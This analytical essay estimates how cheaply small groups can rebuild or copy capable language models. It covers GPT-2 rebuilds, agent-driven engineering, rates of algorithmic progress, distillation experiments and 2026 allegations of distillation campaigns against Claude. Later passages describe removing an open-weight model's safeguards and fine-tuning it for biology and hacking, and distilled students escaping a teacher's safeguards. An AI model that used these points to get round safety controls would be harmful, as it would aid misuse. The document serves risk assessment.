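| GPT-2 rebuild with nanochat | January 2026 | 1 | The person credited on the leaderboard |

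The teams behind leading models grew nearly a hundredfold in eleven years, while the number of people needed to rebuild GPT-2 fell from a handful to one. Both trends are real, but these figures overstate them. Author lists record who got credit, and companies have become more generous with credit. GPT-4's list includes people who tested the model for dangerous behaviour or prepared it for customers, work that a group unconcerned with safety and sales could skip. Nobody has published how many of the 280 people listed were needed to build the model.

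The count of one for nanochat, by contrast, is too low, because it leaves out the hundreds of people whose freely released work let Karpathy build it alone. He took most of the program's improvements from the NanoGPT speedrun, which had dozens of contributors, and relied on text collections and software that other teams had prepared.

That person need not be Karpathy. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes an evening project, inspired by nanochat, whose model scored far above GPT-2's 0.2565 on CORE. The final training run took 43 hours on eight rented chips.

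All of these one-person projects fit on a single machine, so their builders avoided some of the hardest engineering. Another commenter in the discussion that furrypony2718 started described the problems with runs that need thousands of chips. Communication between machines becomes the bottleneck, chips fail constantly, and a faulty chip can corrupt the results without anyone noticing. Teams have to build systems that detect failures and restart the work automatically. People learn much of this by doing it, and only a few organisations own enough chips to give them the practice. This is a reason to doubt that GPT-4 will become as easy to reproduce as GPT-2 did.

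### AI agents in place of engineers

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by writing code, running it and checking the results, could reduce the need for experienced staff. The clearest cases so far come from ordinary software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language. One engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude moved its roughly 535,000 lines in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun, so it had an interest in the result. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), in the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that one engineer at GitHub, with a team's support, led a rebuild of more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. The AI cost about $120,000, and the engineer estimated that the job would once have occupied a whole team for a year or two.

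Rewriting a program suits agents unusually well, because the old version defines what the new one should do and engineers can compare the two automatically. Rebuilding a known AI model has the same advantage over inventing a new capability, since the builder knows what score to reach.

Agents have improved quickly at rebuilding models. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that agents struggled to reproduce known speedrun improvements, even with detailed hints. By March 2026, Karpathy's automated system had found, without human help, all the changes that cut nanochat's training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80. It searched on a smaller model, and the changes also worked on the larger one.

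METR tried to estimate the monetary value of this ability by giving agents money to spend on the NanoGPT speedrun and comparing their progress with what the same money would buy in human labour. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found only improvements that disappeared on retesting. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains, and they made more progress per dollar than people on budgets up to about $3,000, above which people did better.

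Agents have done better with more computing and newer models. The AI company Prime Intellect gave two agents a narrower version of the contest, in which they could change little besides the method of adjusting the weights. After about 10,000 experiments and 14,000 hours of chip time, they beat the human record of 2,990 training steps with a best result of 2,930. At $3 an hour, the chip time would cost $42,000, almost exactly the price of OpenAI's original GPT-2 run. In *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Prime Intellect's later comparison of 18 models, Anthropic's Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, which closed 82% of the gap to a tougher human record.

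Evidence from inside a leading company is more dramatic and harder to check. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Taken literally, it means that about 150 people could do the work of 200, not counting the time they spend supervising Claude. That would be a remarkable change in six months, but 150 people is still far more than the team that built GPT-3. If Claude's share keeps rising at a similar rate, the estimate will soon be out of date.

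Other measures vary widely. METR notes that Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in the code its staff merged with the help of its Mythos model, while staff estimated that their own productivity rose about fourfold. More code doesn't mean proportionally more research. When Anthropic asked 18 staff whether an early version of Mythos could replace a junior researcher after three months of work on the surrounding software, four said it could.

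The long author lists don't show whether agents are shrinking frontier teams, because the most recent list dates from 2024, before agents could do much of this work. Companies may also use agents to attempt more with the same staff, just as they have put their savings on computing into training stronger models. A small group would instead use agents to fill the jobs it can't hire for, including some of the cluster engineering that few people know how to do.

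A group that used agents would still have to pay for the agents' experiments. In METR's trials, computing for experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so agents save a group salaries and recruitment but increase its computing costs. Five people with a few million dollars could gain a great deal from using agents, but with only a few thousand they would soon run out of money for experiments.

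## Estimates of how fast the required computing power falls

The rebuilds of GPT-2 track one weak model in detail. To find a rate for language models in general, researchers have to compare many models from different companies, some of which never disclosed their training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, reports estimates of software progress ranging from 3× to 60× a year. At 3×, a group needs a third of the compute it would have needed a year earlier, and at 60× it needs less than 2%.

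### Lines through the cheapest models

The simpler of the two main methods starts from a capability level, such as a score on a set of tests. A researcher finds the first model that reached that level, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before, and plots their compute against their release dates. The slope of a line through the points gives the rate of software progress at that level. The researcher repeats this for other levels and takes some kind of average of the slopes.

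In December 2025 the researcher Aaron Scher used this method on models from 2023 to 2025. His median estimate was that the required computing power fell 16× a year, and his weighted average was close to 60×. These figures describe catch-up progress, which is software progress for groups that reach a level after someone else has. Such groups can use published techniques and train on a stronger model's output, so the computing power they need may fall faster than it does for a leading company. Catch-up progress is therefore the more relevant rate for the smallest group able to build a capability.

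Each line has only a few points, though, so one unusual pair of models can dominate its slope. Anson Ho, who reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in 2026, gives the extreme example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute required would fall by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million, in a year. It is much more likely that the two companies differed in efficiency than that the whole field improved fivefold in a month. One of Scher's slopes was 30,000× a year, but his overall guess was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

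The method can also make progress look too fast. It selects the model with the lowest compute estimate, so it tends to pick models whose compute was underestimated. And developers train newer models with popular tests in mind, which can raise their scores more than their usefulness.

### Equations fitted to many models

The other method uses all the models, not just those that needed the least compute. Researchers assume an equation that relates capability to compute and date, then fit its constants to the data. Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published the best-known estimate of this kind in 2024. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7× reduction each year, which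 most people round to 3×. The estimate covers only *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out *post-training*, the later stage in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried a simpler equation on newer models. They first combined 38 tests into a single capability score, which let them compare 179 models that had not all taken the same tests. They then assumed that

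*S* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *S* is the score, *F* is training compute, *k* is how much the score gains from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the software. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, a developer can reach the same score with its compute divided by *e*<sup>Δ*b*/*k*</sup>.

Estimating *k* required models that differed in compute but shared the same software. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the required compute fell by a factor of *e*<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6, each year.

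This estimate depends heavily on twelve models. The rate is 4× with *k* from Llama 2 alone and 20× with *k* from Llama 3.1 alone. If extra compute raises a model's score only slightly, the equation attributes more of the improvement to software. Nobody knows why the Llama 3.1 models gave such a different value.

The 2024 study also assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given date, which Ho later acknowledged was a problem. The companies with the best techniques often buy the most compute as well, so it is hard to separate the effects of techniques and compute on their models by fitting an equation. Parker Whitfill, who raised this objection, argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the study found, although the study could also have underestimated it.

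### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates disagree partly because they cover different periods and capture different amounts of the progress from post-training. Developers have put much more effort into post-training since 2023, and the first reasoning models gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as a tenfold increase in compute would have given. Estimates that stop in 2023 miss these gains, and later ones capture only some of them because companies publish so little about the compute they use for post-training.

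Researchers also disagree about whether to include small models trained on a larger model's output, for which they normally count only the compute used to train the small model. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude such models from their main estimate, while Scher kept them. Scher's choice is better for estimating the smallest capable group, because a group that trains a model this way doesn't have to pay for the larger model's training. But the low compute requirement then depends on the larger model's owner letting outsiders use it.

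Ho's best guess in 2026 was that the required computing power falls 10× a year, counting post-training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Ho warned that this guess might change day to day, and found such a fast rate hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3's software about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. As a check, Ho compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI trained with about the same compute in 2025. The much higher MMLU score of gpt-oss-20b implies a rate of 2× to 5× a year. Bengio and colleagues give 2× to 6×.

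Experiments produce lower rates still. In these, researchers train old and new designs themselves under matched conditions, rather than comparing finished models from different companies. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues first put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 6,930-fold, or 2.2× a year, and later revised it to 3,360-fold, or 2.1×. In 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published another experiment, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, which found 1.57× a year between 2019 and 2025. Both experiments used very small models, and neither included post-training.

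### From 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, about as much as GPT-4. At the speed of the January 2026 rebuild of GPT-2, one rented machine with eight H100 chips would take 80 years to do that much computation and cost $17 million. A run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would take the same machine a month and cost $17,000, which many individuals could afford.

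If software progress cuts the required compute by a factor of *a* each year, it falls a thousandfold in ln 1000 / ln *a* years. At 3× a year, that takes 6.9 / 1.1, or 6.3 years. The last column of the table also accounts for cheaper chips, assuming that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much arithmetic each year.

| Software progress per year | Source of the rate | Time for compute to fall 1,000-fold | Time for cost to fall 1,000-fold |
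|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | *pretraining progress is mostly data* | 15.3 years | 8.8 years |
| 2.1× | Gundlach and colleagues, revised | 9.3 years | 6.4 years |
| 3× | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 6.3 years | 4.8 years |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 10× | Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 3.0 years | 2.6 years |
| 16× | Scher's median | 2.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 60× | Scher's weighted average | 1.7 years | 1.6 years |

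Cheaper chips shorten the wait by more than six years at the slowest rate of software progress, but by only about seven weeks at the fastest. The rate at which chips get cheaper is better known than the rate of software progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5× a year over six decades, close to the 1.4× in the table. Nearly all the uncertainty about the date therefore comes from software.

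All the figures in the table depend on the rate staying constant while the required compute falls a thousandfold. A constant rate is doubtful, because some improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

### Improvements that work better at large scale

Most of the evidence for this comes from comparing two designs for language models. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard design before 2017, reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The Transformer, which replaced it, compares all the tokens in a passage with one another. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of small sizes. In runs of around 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach the same loss. At about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, it needed 26 times as much.

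The gap grows because the Transformer gains more from extra compute. Neither design can get its loss below a certain floor. The loss above that floor falls roughly as *F*<sup>−0.093</sup> for the Transformer and *F*<sup>−0.067</sup> for the LSTM, where *F* is compute. Ten times the compute cuts it by 19% for the Transformer and 14% for the LSTM, and the difference compounds with every further tenfold increase.

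The first version of the paper extended the curves to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, roughly its figure for leading models in 2025, and estimated a total gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM. The switch to Transformers accounts for a factor of 846. Another factor of nearly 10 comes from a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between larger models and more text, which, like the switch to Transformers, matters more at large scale. Everything else contributes a factor of only about 2.5. Separate tests of four well-known refinements to the Transformer suggested a combined gain of 3.4×, but the four together gave 1.3×.

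A one-time invention like the Transformer can look like steady progress. If every developer had switched to Transformers in 2017 and then invented nothing more, the compute needed to match any given LSTM would have fallen only once, in 2017. But leading developers increase their training compute about fourfold every year, and each larger Transformer beats an LSTM of its own size by a wider margin. A researcher who compared each year's leading model with an LSTM of equal quality would therefore find a growing efficiency gain, but would find no gain when comparing the same models with an ordinary Transformer.

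Small builders therefore gain less than the headline rates suggest. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research group Forethought, calculates the difference using the first version of Gundlach's figures. Between 2017 and 2025, a builder at the frontier gained 21,400-fold in efficiency, or 3.5× a year. A builder who stayed at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP gained 155-fold, or 1.9× a year, and nearly all of that came from switching to Transformers. A builder at that scale who already used a Transformer in 2018 has gained very little from better designs since.

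The GPT-2 rebuilds fit this picture, since the operations they needed fell by only about 1.5× to 1.7× a year, even with better data. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the researcher Steven Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion about large models. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself, changes to the core learning method since 2018 have cut the required computing power by less than a factor of 10 in total. Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, invited experts to correct the estimate.

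### How far the small experiments can stretch

Gundlach's largest experiments used about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, so the result at 10<sup>23</sup> requires extrapolating the curves across five orders of magnitude. Ho points out that how strongly gains depend on scale may itself depend on the scale of the experiments. The project also had little money for computing. The final experiments ran for three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip, and the LSTMs might have done better with more careful tuning at each size.

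Small errors in the curves have a large effect on the total at that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, holding the result at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP fixed, the revised total of 3,360-fold ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The yearly rate varies less, from about 1.8× to 2.6×, because the total is spread over eleven years.

It is also uncertain how much the savings from other inventions depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of their weights for each token, cut the required computing power by a factor of 2 at any scale. Forethought cites one study that found a saving of 7× at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and another that found 20× at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. Both studies found that the saving grew with scale, but their estimates conflict, since the larger saving was found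 at the smaller scale.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, including Josephson, call improvements that help at any size *compute-independent* and those that need large scale *compute-dependent*. The largest gains they found all came from compute-dependent improvements. These included the Transformer, mixture-of-experts (7× to 11×) and sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the others (about 5× to 7×). Compute-independent improvements gave less than 2× each. They include rotary embeddings, which record word order, and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a model within a steady range.

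The paper's experiments only partly support the split between compute-dependent and compute-independent improvements. Sparse attention was about half as efficient as ordinary attention in a small model and almost as efficient in a model roughly twice the size. That trend was expected, but sparse attention never became the more efficient of the two. Three improvements classed as compute-independent together cut the required compute by a factor of 3.5 in the small model but only 1.8 in the larger one. They may therefore depend on compute after all, although every run stopped after 50,000 steps, long before the models had finished learning.

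Scale dependence is a serious problem for the fitted equations, which assume that a year's progress saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. It affects Scher's method less, because that method directly measures how much compute later models used to reach a level that others had already reached. But Scher's data come from recent models of fairly high capability, so we can't tell from them whether the same rate would continue down to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Taking the two together, I lean towards a fast fall at first and a slower one later.

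### Better training data

Better data has probably saved more compute than better designs. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress comes from better training text. Developers used to train on web pages with little filtering, but they now discard most of what they collect, pay experts to write examples, and use existing models to generate text aimed at particular skills. Ho notes that Surge AI, one supplier of such data, had more than $1 billion in revenue.

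Patel tested the idea directly, using one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. Patel trained models on different combinations of these with up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. The newest text cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Those factors multiply to 44, but the newest recipe and text together cut it only about 15-fold compared with the 2019 pair, which gives the rate of 1.57× a year.

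How much compute better data saves depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on an older set of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The tests mostly used multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so specialised knowledge did little to raise scores. A 12-fold saving on such tests is therefore weak evidence of how much compute better data would save a group that wanted a model skilled in virology or hacking.

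Good data may help small builders more than large ones, whereas better model designs tend to help large builders more. Useless text harms a small model more because the model can learn less in total. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data improved models trained with little compute, but made models worse when there was enough compute to learn from all of it. The best public collections are free, so even a group with one machine can benefit from them. Such a group can't download the expert-written data that leading companies buy, but it may get some of the benefit by training on the output of those companies' models.

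### The price of running a model

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running models at a fixed level of performance fell 5× to 10× a year between April 2024 and October 2025. The paper calculated the cost of putting each model through a whole test, not just the price per token, because newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Its largest sample had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

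Some of this fall came from companies cutting prices to compete and from cheaper chips, rather than from better software. To remove the effect of competition, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep their prices close to costs. They then divided the fall in these models' prices by the fall in chip prices. The remaining fall was about 3× a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5× to 6.8× on GPQA Diamond.

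That is very close to the 2.7× a year that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found for training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the match as a sign that the two kinds of measurement agree. Byrnes thinks it is a coincidence, because running costs fall mainly as developers use their largest models to train better small ones, while the training estimate mostly reflects the Transformer's growing advantage at scale. If Byrnes is right, small, cheap models will keep improving only as long as somebody pays to train large ones.

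The rate also depends on the level of performance. The price of reaching the highest scores on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7. A new capability may therefore become much cheaper to use within months, well before a small group could train a model that has it. But the newest capabilities remain expensive. The average cost of running these tests on new models stayed flat or rose over the period, and a single run through a set of programming tasks cost thousands of dollars for some models.

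## Experiments in copying a strong model cheaply

The highest estimates of how fast compute requirements are falling include models made by distillation, in which a *student* model learns from the output of a stronger *teacher*. In the cheapest experiment described here, about $20 of computing doubled an existing model's score on a hard mathematics exam. That model had probably cost its developer several million dollars to train.

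### How a student learns from a teacher

The developer first collects prompts, such as mathematics problems, and has the teacher answer them. If the answers can be checked, the developer discards the bad ones. The student then trains on the rest by predicting each token from the tokens before it, and the training software adjusts the student's weights to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's answers.

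"Closer" can mean two things. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If *z*<sub>*i*</sub> is the teacher's score for token *i*, its probability is

*p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*T*) = exp(*z*<sub>*i*</sub>/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z*<sub>*j*</sub>/*T*),

where *T*, the temperature, controls how evenly the probability spreads. Suppose three tokens have scores of 5, 3 and 0. At *T* = 1 their probabilities are 88%, 12% and 0.6%. At *T* = 2 they are 69%, 25% and 6%, so the less likely tokens have more influence on the student's training.

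A developer who can see these probabilities trains the student to match all of them. With *q*<sub>*i*</sub> for the student's probabilities and *y* for the token that really came next in the training text, the usual loss is

*Loss* = *α* · [−ln *q*<sub>*y*</sub>(1)] + (1 − *α*) · *T*<sup>2</sup> · Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*T*) · ln[*p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*T*)/*q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*T*)].

The first part penalises the student for giving the real next token a low probability. The second part is zero when the student's predictions match the teacher's and grows as they diverge. The developer chooses *α* to set the balance between the two parts, and the factor *T*<sup>2</sup> keeps that balance steady when the temperature changes.

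A developer who has only the teacher's text uses a simpler loss, −Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ln *q*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub>), which adds up the penalty for each token *y*<sub>*t*</sub> that the teacher wrote. The text shows one token at each position but not the teacher's probabilities. In the example, the third token would appear only about once in 170 tries at *T* = 1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that "distillation" originally meant matching the full probabilities, but people now use it for both methods. Customers of closed models usually get only text. This limits them less when the teacher writes out its reasoning, because a worked solution thousands of tokens long contains the intermediate steps as well as the answer.

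### DistilBERT's head start

In 2019, Victor Sanh and three colleagues at Hugging Face used the full method to build DistilBERT, with Google's BERT, a model that fills in missing words, as the teacher. DistilBERT had 66 million parameters to BERT's 110 million and kept 97% of BERT's score on a standard set of language tests. Training took about 90 hours on eight V100 chips, which would have cost roughly $2,000 at cloud prices of the time.

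The team built the student from every second layer of BERT. When they started from random weights instead, the test score fell by 3.7 points. Removing the part of the loss that matched BERT's probabilities lowered the score by 3.0 points. The inherited weights therefore mattered at least as much as BERT's predictions. An outsider who could see only a model's text would have had neither the weights nor the probabilities.

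### Small reasoning models in early 2025

By 2025, outsiders could get a similar head start by downloading a strong open-weight model. Three teams built on versions of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, within a few weeks of one another. The NovaSky team at Berkeley made Sky-T1. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, mostly at Stanford and the University of Washington, made s1. DeepSeek distilled its own reasoning model, R1, into several smaller models.

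In the table, AIME is a 30-question American mathematics exam, and GPQA Diamond is the set of difficult science questions used earlier to track prices. The costs are based on an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour.

| Model | Teacher | Examples | Final training run | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before distillation | None | None | None | 17% or 27% | 46% or 49% |
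| Sky-T1 | Alibaba's QwQ | 17,000 | 8 H100s, 19 hours, about $450 | 43% | 57% |
| s1 | Google's Gemini | 1,000 | 16 H100s, 26 minutes, about $20 | 57% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | Cost not published | 73% | 62% |

The first row has two figures because the Berkeley and s1 teams tested the same model and got different scores. On AIME the difference was three questions, so small gaps between the other rows mean little. The s1 model got its score with a trick that made it reason for longer before answering. Without the trick, it got 50% on AIME.

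The $20 is the price of one short run. It leaves out the team's time, their trial runs, the 59,000 candidate questions from which they chose the final thousand, and the cost of training Qwen. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, puts the training compute for the 32-billion-parameter version at about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. At the rate used earlier to price a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, that is about $6 million, or 300,000 times the cost of the run that produced s1.

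Most of the mathematics must have been in Qwen already, since a thousand worked problems are too few to teach the subject. The s1 team's comparisons support this. Training on all 59,000 examples gave about the same scores as training on the selected thousand, but took 394 chip-hours instead of 7. Training on a thousand examples picked at random gave clearly worse results on AIME. Qwen seems to have learned mainly to work at length and check itself, using knowledge it already had. The Berkeley team saw only modest gains when they tried their method on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, which fits this explanation.

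Qwen still learned more from the teacher than from trial and error alone. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without a teacher, rewarding correct answers, and it scored 47% on AIME, compared with 73% for the distilled version.

Smaller students learned less. In Epoch AI's list of R1's students, the AIME score fell from 73% for the model with 32 billion parameters to 29% for the one with 1.5 billion. On GPQA Diamond it fell from 62% to 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The smallest student still scored 84% on MATH, an easier set of mathematics problems, but it was built on a version of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, so R1 may have contributed little to that score.

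The results of early 2025 mean that a few researchers with one rented machine could add a new skill to a strong model within a day, although they could not have made the strong model themselves.

### How the cost moves to the pioneer

The first developer of a model pays for the failed experiments, the expert-written data and the full training run, while a follower who distils that model pays for its answers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's 800,000 examples contained about 4 billion tokens. At the running cost given earlier for a model of GPT-4's quality, an outsider could buy that much text for less than $20,000 plus the provider's margin. By comparison, the final training run for DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, cost $5.6 million.

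A developer that sells access to a strong model can't easily prevent copying, because the answers its customers pay for can also be used as training data. It can hide the model's reasoning, limit who may buy access, or keep its best model private, but each of these makes the product less useful or reduces sales.

Some groups come close to matching a strong model without training on its outputs. RoseTTAFold, a protein-structure model from a small academic team, approached AlphaFold 2's accuracy in seven months, when the team knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design. It scored 80 on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about half the compute. For this kind of biological model, knowing that the method worked helped a great deal.

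The saving from distilling a general model is harder to measure. Epoch AI found that models distilled from R1 needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models with the same score on GPQA Diamond, and at least a hundred times less on MATH. A developer who cares about one narrow skill can therefore save far more than one who wants a good all-round model. Epoch AI guesses that the saving for broad ability is several-fold, probably less than tenfold. The evidence for this is thin. Part of it is that OpenAI's "mini" models seem to be several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time.

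### The 2026 allegations against Chinese developers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude in breach of its terms of service. It counted 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and 13 million by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the claims.

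In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back.

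The counts in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, were much higher.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu, maker of the GLM models | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
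| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The companies may not have used every exchange as a training example. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own, saving at least some of the exchanges for training. Even so, Epoch AI, assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange, estimated that MiniMax alone could have collected 100 billion tokens by February, 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1.

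The most disputed claim came in July, when White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest public model, to build Kimi K3, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, replied that Fable had come out only about 15 days before K3, and joked that training a frontier model in that time would be a Guinness record. 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site, reported the exchange in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. China's government also rejected the claim, and researchers quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) pointed to the lack of evidence.

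Xia's timing argument works well against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers. It is weaker against the idea that Moonshot added some of those answers in a last round of training, which took hours for the small models of 2025. But Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's activity mostly concerns Anthropic's Opus models, and the only company it describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu. The public case that Moonshot copied Claude is therefore much stronger than the case that it copied Fable.

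Nearly all of that case comes from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips to China. Anthropic says it traced accounts through network addresses, payment patterns and other records, but outsiders can't inspect those records. One independent method is to compare the words and phrases that different models overuse. By that test, DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on OpenAI's text to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI doubts how much such evidence proves, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's output.

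The accused companies are large, with many staff and chips, so their campaigns are little direct evidence of how small a group could copy a model. The experiments of early 2025 are better evidence. Anthropic looks for prompts that arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, so a team that needs only a thousand answers would be much harder to notice.

### What copying leaves out

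The abilities a student model lacks depend partly on its size. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that require recalling many facts, and would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Some reasoning skills also seem to require large-scale practice, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its mistakes, so a follower still has to build the tasks and pay for the computing.

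Other gaps may arise because the teacher model refuses some requests. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Kimi K3 typically matched or came just behind the best closed models in general tests, with some brittleness. It did far worse in the British and American governments' tests of offensive hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain few examples of that skill.

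If that is right, the safeguards on a pioneer's model would also limit what its imitators can do. Zhipu's experience gives this idea some support. According to Anthropic, the company tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up when the safeguards got in the way, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Imitators can choose which model to copy, so they would be limited only by the safeguards on the least guarded strong model on the market.

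But Anthropic found in its own experiments that distilling a frontier model could help a student reach dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. The student does not inherit the teacher's safeguards. K3 is also not a clean test, since nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Claude's output went into it, and the company may simply have put less effort into training it to hack.

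Other results cast doubt on a fixed ceiling for copied models. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular found K3 substantially more reliable on long hacking tasks than the open-weight models Irregular had tested before. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that secretly distilled models don't reproduce the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, and gave the hacking ability of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. A direct test would be to train two copies of one base model on the same teacher's answers, with the hacking material removed for one of them, and compare the results.

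### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A group can also take an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and train it for harmful tasks, so a developer deciding whether to publish a model has to consider what it could do after such training. OpenAI tried to find this out before it released gpt-oss in August 2025.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imitated a capable attacker by training an open-weight OpenAI model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating a biological threat and let it browse the web during training. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the resulting models with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight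 models from other developers.

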